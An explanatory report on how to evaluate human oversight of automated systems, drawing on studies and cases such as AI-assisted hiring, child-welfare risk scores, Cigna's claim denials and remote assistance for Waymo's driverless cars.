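The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct an AI system that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 528 people do sums and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended partly on how one of the people they chose had performed.

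The researchers split the professionals into three groups of roughly equal size. One group had no AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, the professionals favoured men and disadvantaged Italian applicants. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, despite the warning.

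The professionals did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet the advice reversed the difference between men and women, because a small influence on many choices can do this without anyone obeying the AI blindly. An evaluator who looked only at overrides would have seen professionals reject the advice in nearly half of these cases, and might have concluded that they were limiting the AI's influence.

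EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission group, concludes from the study that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people whose main task is to pick successful applicants. It is weaker evidence about overseers whose job is to prevent discrimination, because the researchers paid participants for how well their chosen applicants performed, not for fairness. Still, many real overseers probably face similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

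### How far laboratory results carry over to work

Some features of a laboratory test probably make overseers look too good. Participants know they are being studied, the session ends before boredom or habit sets in, and errors are usually common. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts standard laboratory searches, in which half the images contain a target, with breast screening in North America, where three or four women in every thousand have cancer.

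Other features of laboratory tests make overseers look worse than they are. The screen is unfamiliar, there is no colleague to ask, and participants may have much less information than usual. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw only six facts about each applicant, though they thought their strength lay in assessing an applicant's particular situation. An evaluator can rarely tell whether these distortions outweigh the ones that make overseers look better, so a laboratory detection rate is a poor basis for estimating how much harm overseers prevent at work.

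The airport data are more encouraging, because a planted test at work predicted who would find real items, even though its scores were too high. But Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mitroff and co-authors that found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

Comparisons between designs should carry over better than absolute scores, because many of the distortions affect both designs equally. But comparisons can still fail when the task changes, as the disappointing result of judging first suggests. Vaccaro and co-authors also caution that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how organisations use AI. A city could reasonably use a laboratory experiment to choose between two review screens. To find out how many errors its caseworkers catch, it would then need to plant errors in the real queue at close to their normal frequency.

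## Reading the records of a system in use

The software that shows an AI system's outputs to an overseer often also records what the overseer did with them. These logs cover every shift, and an evaluator can read them without disturbing the work or adding made-up test cases to anyone's queue. Their main weakness is that they don't record whether the overseer's actions were right.

### What logs can show

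| Record | What an evaluator can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Whether overseers had time to read what they approved | An open file may mean a lunch break, and a batch approval gives one time for many outputs |
| Overrides | Which outputs overseers reject, and on which shifts | Random overrides can produce the same rate as skilled ones |
| Escalations | Which cases overseers find too hard or lack the authority to decide | Overseers may pass cases on to save time |
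| Stops | How often and how quickly overseers halt a process | A needless stop looks like a justified one until somebody investigates |
| Complaints and appeals | Some of the errors that overseers missed | Many people never complain, or never learn that there was an error |
| Reversals | Which decisions somebody later changed | New information may have arrived after the first decision |

An average review time can hide reviews that were too short for anyone to have read the claim. Suppose reading a housing claim takes at least 40 seconds. A caseworker might average two minutes per claim and still accept 30% of them in under 40 seconds. An evaluator should therefore report the share of reviews that were too short as well as the average. Long reviews are weaker evidence of whether she read the claim, because she may have been doing something else during that time.

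Complaints and reversals are better evidence of whether a decision was right, but they come late. If a city's appeals take six months, a rise in successful appeals in September mostly reflects how well caseworkers were doing in March.

### Recording what the overseer saw

An evaluator who reopens a March claim in June may see a different file from the one the caseworker saw. The family may have sent new payslips, or the developers may have updated the system so that it now gives a different answer. The evaluator could then blame the caseworker for missing something that wasn't there. To prevent this, the software has to save several things at the time of the decision:

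- the output as it appeared on the screen, with any score, explanation or warning
- the version of the system and the input data that it used
- the other information available to the overseer, and which documents they opened
- when the output appeared, when the overseer acted, and how many outputs they handled in the same action
- who decided, what they did and what reason they gave

The software should also link each decision to any later escalation, reversal or appeal. Without that link, a city may know that families won 50 appeals last year but not whether a caseworker had reviewed those claims or how long the reviews took.

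Saving all this for every claim means storing a lot of personal data and watching staff closely. A city could reasonably keep the full record for a random sample of claims and a shorter one for the rest, as long as it chooses the sample before anyone knows which claims will lead to problems.

### Finding the errors that overseers accepted

In the housing example, the evaluator knew which 200 of the system's 10,000 decisions were wrong, but a city reading its own logs doesn't. The city can see that the caseworker overrode 610 decisions and accepted 9,390. The errors she missed are among the 9,390, but hardly anyone has a reason to look at a claim again once she and the system agree. Without knowing how many errors she missed, the city can't calculate her detection rate.

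The remedy is an audit sample, a random selection of accepted outputs that independent reviewers check again. Suppose they recheck 300 of the 9,390 and find that 3 are wrong. They also recheck all 610 overrides and find that 120 were justified. Then:

Missed errors ≈ 9,390 × 3 / 300 ≈ 94

Detection rate ≈ 120 / (120 + 94) ≈ 56%

The true figures in the example are 80 missed errors and 60%, so the estimate is quite close, but this is partly luck. With only three errors in the sample, the 95% interval for the number of missed errors runs from about 19 to 272, and the detection rate could be anywhere from 31% to 86%. (These intervals use the exact binomial method, which is more cautious than the Wilson formula when the count is very small.)

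| Accepted outputs rechecked | Found wrong | Estimated missed errors (95% interval) | Estimated detection rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 (0 to 115) | 100% (51% to 100%) |
| 300 | 3 | 94 (19 to 272) | 56% (31% to 86%) |
| 1,500 | 15 | 94 (53 to 154) | 56% (44% to 70%) |

Even if a manager finds no errors among 300 rechecked claims, the caseworker could still be missing nearly half of the system's errors. If each recheck takes 15 minutes, 300 take 75 hours and 1,500 take 375, so many organisations will have to accept a wide interval or combine several months of samples.

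The city can find out whether the caseworker's review reduces the number of errors by rechecking only her overrides. She corrected 120 errors and created 490, so her review added a net 370 wrong decisions, however many other errors she missed. The city needs the audit sample of accepted outputs to find out how many of the system's errors still get through.

Reviewers can use their time better if they recheck a larger share of the claims that are likely to be wrong. Suppose the caseworker accepted 1,000 claims in under 40 seconds and 8,390 more slowly. The reviewers recheck 150 from each group and find six errors among the fast ones and one among the slow ones. That implies about 96 missed errors in total, with 1,000 × 6/150 = 40 in the fast group and 8,390 × 1/150 ≈ 56 in the slow group. The reviewers have to estimate each group separately, because pooling the results and applying 7/300 to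 all 9,390 claims would give 219 missed errors, more than twice as many.

The reviewers also make mistakes, which matters more than usual because errors are so rare among accepted claims. If reviewers mark 1% of correct decisions as wrong, they will report about three errors in a sample of 300 that contains none. A second reviewer should check every apparent error. Neither reviewer should know what the caseworker or the system decided, since they could otherwise defer to that decision, as the caseworker may have deferred to the system. Mixing some overridden claims into the sample would help, because the reviewers then couldn't assume that the caseworker had accepted the system's decision on every claim.

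In a hospital, someone like the senior radiologist in Gaube and colleagues' CT example could review the random sample, provided they are not also responsible for keeping the department's error count low.

An audit sample finds errors that actually occurred, rather than ones an evaluator chose to plant, but only if reviewers can detect them from the case file. If a family never managed to upload a payslip, the caseworker and both reviewers may agree on the wrong income. When real errors are rare, planting errors gives a precise detection rate from fewer cases, so it makes sense to use both methods and investigate if their results differ.

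### A fault that separated the right score from the wrong one

Occasionally a system breaks in a way that lets researchers see how overseers respond to wrong outputs in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied such a fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Workers on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide whether to "screen in" each call, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child having to leave home was high enough, the tool marked the case as a mandatory screen-in, and the worker could skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

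The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen some incorrect scores, though most of these were close to the right ones. The researchers recalculated the score each case should have had and compared it with the score the worker saw. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

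They looked for omission errors, where a worker fails to act because the system didn't flag a problem, and commission errors, where a worker acts on a wrong recommendation. Workers seemed good at avoiding omission errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. When investigation should have been mandatory, they investigated about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal from the home was more than 12 points too low.

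The results for commission errors were more mixed. Workers screened in 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken marks, so the gap between correct and mistaken marks must have been somewhat wider. Workers apparently recognised some mistaken marks, but they still screened in most of those cases. What the caller said may have justified a visit anyway, so this doesn't mean that workers were obeying the tool. Outside the highest range of scores, the researchers found no clear sign that workers corrected for scores that were too high.

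"Wrong" here means different from the score the working model would have given, which could itself have been a poor estimate of the child's risk. The researchers had some evidence about actual need, because social workers decided after each investigation whether to offer the family services. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, families received services in more than half of those whose score was too low and in 15% of the others. That supports the judgement of the workers who screened the calls. But the calls they screened out were not investigated, so the study could not measure how many children in need of help they missed.

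The workers had some advantages that many overseers lack. They had heard the call, they could look up the family's records themselves, and those records were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after the tool is introduced would do as well, but they can't tell from their data, which end in December 2017.

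The study was possible only because the county still had the scores that workers had seen. The researchers couldn't reproduce the fault, so they couldn't work out what the broken tool would have displayed for earlier calls. Some inputs had also changed for ordinary reasons, such as a new view of which adult had harmed the child. An organisation that finds a fault should save the wrong outputs and the decisions that followed before it corrects anything. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately giving workers wrong scores in real cases would be unethical, which makes records of an accidental fault especially valuable.

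### What 1.2 seconds can prove

The Cigna doctors described at the start had much less information to work with. ProPublica took the average of 1.2 seconds per rejected claim from internal spreadsheets. Cigna calls that figure inaccurate but gives no alternative in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), which its lawyers and the patients' lawyers filed together.

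The average of 1.2 seconds per claim is hard to interpret because doctors signed claims in batches. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, published by Becker's, reports Cigna's statement that each mismatched claim went to a physician for individual review, with no more than 50 sent at a time. At the average rate, a batch of 50 takes one minute, but a doctor might spend that minute scanning the list, or might sign immediately and leave the next batch open. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that 50 claims took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each.

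An evaluator can avoid the timing problem by using the number of claims. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to Cigna's spreadsheet. If she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. This calculation still depends on the spreadsheet. Former Cigna doctors said its figures were total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them. But the true average time per claim could be several times ProPublica's figure and still be too short to open a patient's file.

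How much this matters depends on what the doctors were supposed to check. In its public reply, Cigna emphasises that PxDx applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after the patient has had the treatment. Cigna also says that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that a treating physician can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code. In court, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The 94% figure helps in judging whether the software is reasonable, but it doesn't measure the doctors' work, because they saw only claims from the other 6%.

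Cigna's account in the joint report is more useful for judging the oversight. Cigna says that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. If so, they could catch the software misapplying a policy, which might take only seconds. But they were looking at much the same information as the software. If the treating physician had entered the wrong code, or the patient had an unusual reason for needing the test, a doctor could have missed it even with much more time to review the claim.

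Appeals can't fill this gap. In May 2023, ProPublica reported that a congressional committee had asked Cigna for documents about PxDx. The committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. About 16% of all refusals were therefore overturned. The share that were wrong could be anywhere from about 16%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, to about 96%, if all of those were wrong. These figures also concern a different process from PxDx, and Cigna expected far fewer appeals under PxDx.

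Cigna would have learned far more from an audit sample. Independent doctors could have rechecked 300 of the 300,000 rejected claims against the patients' records, enough to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 10% error rate. The precision depends mainly on the number of claims sampled, so it hardly matters that 300 is only 0.1% of the total.

The courts have not yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits. It let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. The judge wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request "allegedly cannot even provide oversight", but a court ruling on a motion to dismiss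 must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Courthouse News reported that he also said merely having a medical director push the button would conflict with the plan's plain language.

The court had already dismissed objections to the use of PxDx from three of the six plaintiffs, based on Cigna's account of its records. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx rejection produced its own letter and that there were no such letters for those three patients. The patients alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of this, so the court accepted that PxDx had not handled the three patients' claims. People affected by a decision can seldom check such records themselves, so an evaluator has good reason to get them directly from the system rather than rely on the organisation's summary.

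Since then, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026). The two sides proposed 11 January 2027 as the deadline for Cigna to oppose the patients' request to represent a wider class. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### When overseers work to the metric

People tend to produce more of what they know their employer is counting. Nobody has shown that Cigna's doctors worked faster because of its monthly scorecards of their speed, though, and the company says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Spatola argues in an opinion piece that productivity targets encourage officials to accept outputs routinely, and asks whether agencies measure speed while ignoring a long-term loss of vigilance.

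A metric meant to improve oversight can make it worse. Suppose the city worries about rubber-stamping and orders every caseworker to override at least 5% of decisions. One careful caseworker has been overriding only 40 of every 10,000. Of those 40 decisions, 27 were wrong and 13 were right, so 186 of the 10,000 are wrong after her review. She now needs 500 overrides. If she picks the other 460 at random, the manager's dashboard will show that she has met the target, but she will have caught about eight more errors and created about 452 new ones, raising the number of wrong decisions to about 630.

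The logs would probably contain some signs of this. Many caseworkers might finish the month at 5.1% or 5.2%, with hardly anyone just below 5%. Overrides might bunch in the last days of the month, or make only trivial changes, such as altering a payment by one euro. None of these signs is conclusive. Overrides could also rise at the end of the month because harder claims arrive then, so the evaluator should compare the pattern with the months before the target existed.

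Rechecking the overrides is a better test. In the example, the share of overrides that were justified would fall from 27 of 40 (about 68%) to 35 of 500 (7%). If the target had instead made her read more carefully, she would have found more real errors, and the share would have fallen much less.

Staff may take shortcuts to meet other targets too. If reviews must last at least 40 seconds, some caseworkers will leave the file open and look at their phones. The log would then show many reviews lasting 41 or 42 seconds, for simple and complicated claims alike, with few documents opened. If managers reward a low number of appeals, staff may make it harder to appeal, so the evaluator should check whether appeals fell while the audit sample found as many errors as before. If managers count escalations as a sign of care, caseworkers may escalate any case that looks tedious, and colleagues will return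 most of these cases unchanged.

An audit sample is harder to game because caseworkers don't know which claims the reviewers will recheck, so their surest way to do well is to decide every claim correctly. The audit stops working if caseworkers can find out which claims are in the sample, or if the reviewers' manager would rather not hear about errors. The city should therefore have somebody outside the department draw the sample after the caseworkers have made their decisions.

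## Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks employ remote staff to help when a vehicle's software can't decide what to do. Outsiders can't check this work because the companies keep most of their logs private. The public evidence is mainly an official account of one wrong answer given by remote staff, the companies' letters to a US senator, and reports of a power cut during which vehicles sent more requests for help than the staff could answer.

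### Driving, assisting and monitoring

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle from a distance. A remote assistant guides a vehicle that drives itself, for example by answering a question or suggesting a path around an obstacle. A fleet monitor watches many vehicles for signs of trouble. Companies and researchers use these terms inconsistently, so an evaluator should go by what the staff can actually do.

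Aurora's remote staff only advise its driverless trucks, which follow a suggestion only if they can do so safely, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Senator Edward Markey published this letter with those of six other companies. Tesla says in its letter that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, taking control at 2 mph or less and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it has no remote drivers. It has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

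Human oversight requires both monitoring and intervening. Someone monitoring a fleet is overseeing it if they can act on a problem, such as by ordering cars to pull over. A remote driver who takes over from a failing system has intervened, but is then driving the car rather than overseeing it. Remote assistance is harder to classify. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that assistants do not continuously watch any vehicle and only respond to requests. This leaves most of the monitoring to the car, so an assistant can correct a mistake only if the car's software first flags uncertainty.

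Even excellent assistants can't correct a misreading if the car never sends them a question. Suppose a company's cars misread 100 dangerous situations, send a question in 30 of them, and get the right answer in time in 27. The assistants have handled 90% of the questions correctly, but 73 of the 100 misreadings remain uncorrected. Someone else, perhaps a reviewer of recorded trips, would have to find the 70 that never produced a question.

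### What distance changes

A remote assistant has only camera images and whatever else the company chooses to send, whereas a driver in the car can feel it brake, hear a siren and turn to look behind. The assistant also enters the scene suddenly, and situation awareness takes time to build. Waymo's assistants typically spend only seconds on a request before they return to a pool and receive one from another car. Someone who supervises several vehicles at once must also divide their attention between them.

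*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of research on remote operation, concludes that these conditions can reduce situation awareness, increase workload and make it harder to intervene in time. It contrasts them with commercial plans for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles.

Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and the moment a person's response reaches it. For a remote driver, it includes the video delay, the driver's reaction time and the time the command takes to travel back. In 300 milliseconds, a car at 30 mph covers about 4 metres, and one at Tesla's limit of 10 mph covers about 1.3. Latency matters less for remote assistance, because the vehicle still brakes for itself and has often stopped already. But an assistant working from an old picture may give an answer that is no longer true.

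Simulators let researchers study these problems without endangering anyone. In one study, 15 employees of the truck maker Scania supervised ten simulated trucks travelling between two freight hubs. They used one workstation for monitoring and assistance and another, with a steering wheel and pedals, for remote driving. Sessions lasted about an hour and a half and included five kinds of event. In one event, a bathtub blocked the road and the participant had to decide whether the truck could cross the side line to get past. In another, the participant had to drive a truck to a loading bay.

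After each event, participants rated their mental effort, time pressure, frustration and performance on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. They also thought aloud as they worked. Many found the loading bay stressful because the cameras showed too little of the surroundings, and several participants missed incoming alarms. Switching between monitoring, assisting and driving was easier than the researchers had expected. Several participants thought they could monitor ten trucks if nothing else went wrong, but worried about several problems arising at once.

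The workload ratings did not differ significantly between events, which isn't surprising with 15 participants. More importantly, the ratings show how hard the work felt rather than how often participants made mistakes. An evaluator could get a better estimate of mistakes by randomly varying the transmission delay and the number of vehicles, and measuring the share of correct answers and how long participants took to reach them. To measure situation awareness, researchers can freeze the simulation and ask participants where the other vehicles are and what those vehicles are likely to do next.

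### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required approaching drivers to stop. A vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus while it was loading pupils, according to the preliminary account *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

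An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had gone by, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and the car behind it then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

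The car behaved correctly until the assistant answered, so the human introduced the error, much as in a false intervention. But the car might have set off even without the assistant. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, and they had made this mistake before. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), its cars had sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off while its signals were still on. Waymo had already updated the software to correct this.

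All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The safeguard probably works better for some kinds of advice than for others. If an assistant suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the car sent a question about a bus's signals because its software could not interpret them with confidence, it has much less basis for rejecting the assistant's answer.

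The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the person lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. The assistant's location makes the licence explanation less likely, since the assistants Waymo describes as holding foreign licences work in the Philippines. An outdated picture also seems less likely, because the usual transmission delay from Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds, although the connection could have been unusually bad that morning. The assistant might have seen the lights between flashes, or taken the passing cars as a sign that the signals were off. These are guesses, but Waymo could test them by showing assistants recordings with and without each feature and comparing their answers.

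A wrong "Yes" makes the car wait a little longer, but a wrong "No" can endanger a child. If the wrong "No" is 1,000 times as bad, an assistant should answer "No" only when the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. An assistant who is unsure needs an answer such as "can't tell" that keeps the car where it is.

In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but hit a pupil who had run into the road from between two vehicles, and she reported minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) says that a remote assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. This may have reduced further harm, but it could not have prevented the collision. Waymo's letter explains that remote assistance isn't designed to avoid collisions in real time, so a low crash rate is weak evidence of how well the assistants do their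 job.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. After a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, for example, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide.

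The assistant in Novi could easily end up in this position, because they gave a plainly wrong answer just before the car moved. But Waymo had decided how to word the question, what the assistant would see, and that one person's answer was enough. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility include having power over the outcome and knowing enough about the situation. The assistant had the power, since they could have kept the car waiting. Whether they knew enough depends on what the screen showed. If it clearly showed flashing lights and an extended stop arm, the assistant deserves part of the blame, and Elish's term would fit the case badly.

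Regulators have so far concentrated on the company and its software, but staff face quicker consequences from the company itself. Waymo says it decertifies assistants instantly for mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. This protects road users from someone who may repeat the mistake, but it doesn't help if the next assistant gets the same unclear picture. Aurora says it investigates how user errors occur and may change its tools or procedures in response. An evaluator could ask both companies how many mistakes led to a change in the interface and how many led only to retraining.

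### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. On 31 March his office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), based on their replies and further correspondence. The office found that the delay between vehicles and remote staff varied widely.

| Company | Usual one-way transmission delay | Worst case | Location of remote staff |
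|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No figure | No figure | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | No figure | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure | United States |
| Tesla | No figure | No figure | Texas and California |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No figure | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
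| Zoox | No figure | 333 ms | United States |

Markey's office cites research by Neumeier and co-authors suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what length of delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The companies reply that their vehicles remain in control and stop safely if the connection fails. This is a good answer to the concern about such short delays, provided the vehicle can find a safe place to stop, but it doesn't address the longer wait for an assistant to become free and understand the scene. Waymo says that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but gives no figure for the longest waits.

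Markey's office objects that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. Waymo replies that they must have clean driving records, learn local road rules, pass a test for each type of request and retrain every six months. It also reserves its most complex tasks for staff in the United States. A US licence would be some evidence that an assistant knows what a school bus's stop arm means. The share of school-bus questions that each centre answers correctly would be much better evidence, but neither Waymo nor Markey gives it.

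Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work. The letters don't show which arrangement produces fewer errors.

All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants intervene. May Mobility argued that the figures would be misleading because companies don't measure them in the same way. Waymo called the number of requests a trade secret and said it was not material to understanding how well its system drives. The second claim is reasonable, since a car that asks for help more often may be more cautious. But without the number of requests, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has enough assistants. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Those are shares of an undisclosed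 total, so they don't show how much help its vehicles need.

The missing evidence probably exists, because Waymo logs every interaction and measures its assistants' correctness and handling time, and Tesla audits a random selection of requests for help. Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025. The auditors visited a centre and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed an industry standard. This is useful, but it doesn't show how often the assistants are right.

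### How many requests 70 people can handle

Waymo says that on 17 February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time. Then:

Capacity = 70 × 3,600 / 30 = 8,400 requests an hour

Capacity per vehicle = 8,400 / 3,000 = 2.8 requests an hour

If each vehicle sends two requests an hour, the assistants are busy 71% of the time and hardly any car waits. If each sends four, 12,000 requests arrive in an hour, which is 3,600 more than the assistants can handle. After ten minutes:

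Requests waiting = 3,600 × 10 / 60 = 600

Wait for the next request = 600 / 8,400 × 60 ≈ 4.3 minutes

Doubling the demand therefore raises the wait from almost nothing to more than four minutes. Waymo hasn't published the 30-second figure or the request rates used here, so the calculation doesn't show that its assistants are overloaded on an ordinary day.

Some of the simplifications make the staffing look better than it is. Waymo certifies people separately for each kind of request, so not all 70 can answer every kind, and the total includes the team that handles collisions. Other simplifications make the staffing look worse than it is. Some vehicles are always parked or charging, and many requests need no answer because the car resolves them first. A car that is stopped while it waits also sends no new requests. If no waiting car sent new requests, about 400 requests would be waiting after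 ten minutes instead of 600, and the queue would eventually level off at about 830 cars, each waiting about six minutes.

Chance alone is unlikely to cause such a queue. If requests arrived independently and kept the assistants busy 90% of the time, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of just over a second. The danger comes from events that make many cars need help at once. A fixed ratio of vehicles to assistants offers little protection, because it stays the same when requests per vehicle double.

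### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

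At the rate assumed above, 70 assistants could have answered 7,000 requests in 50 minutes. If every crossing had produced one request and the requests had been spread over several hours, there would have been little or no backlog. But the requests may have come in a short burst or taken much longer than 30 seconds each, or fewer assistants may have been available. Cars that never got across could also have sent many of the requests. Mobile phone networks failed too, so some cars may have lost contact. Waymo's explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a minute-by-minute record of requests and answers.

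The delay also affected people handling the emergency. A city 911 dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, a city official said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a hearing in March, Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed its responses to both the hotline and its cars, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. An evaluator who tested the two services separately on a quiet day would probably have missed that a surge could slow both.

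Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The software did, however, determine how many questions reached the staff. Answering each question faster might not have solved the whole problem. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to move them in a particular order. An assistant who sees one car at a time cannot easily work out that order.

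The effect on emergency services is still hard to measure. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but said its records could not give a complete account. Waymo told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

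Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, with fewer questions to remote assistants. This will reduce safety little and free up staff for harder cases if the assistants had almost always confirmed what the cars were about to do. But if they had often stopped a car from making a dangerous crossing, asking them less often removes a useful check. Waymo could find out which is true by counting in its logs how often an answer changed what the car was going to do, and how often that change was right.

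Nissan planned for regular human help from the start. In its Seamless Autonomous Mobility project, developed with NASA, remote "mobility managers" would use live video to guide driverless cars around obstacles. A study of the project likened this to a call centre rather than a centralised control room. The study compared the plan with a traffic management system in Los Angeles and argued that Nissan's approach normalised intervention, making delays while a person decided an ordinary part of driving. The study analysed a promotional video, which shows what Nissan imagined rather than how well the managers would have performed. But the argument helps explain the blackout, because a company that relies on human answers in ordinary traffic has to plan for most of its cars needing one on the same day.

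### Later findings and rules

The school-bus problem has continued. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo's software update had worked. Most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of incidents in which an assistant had answered a question. An evaluator would need that number to separate human errors from software errors. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the NTSB's investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

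Waymo told CBS that it passes thousands of school buses safely every week and does better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, a fair comparison requires knowing how many buses each group encountered. Even if Waymo is right, that would show that the cars and assistants together outperform human drivers, not that the assistants make the cars safer.

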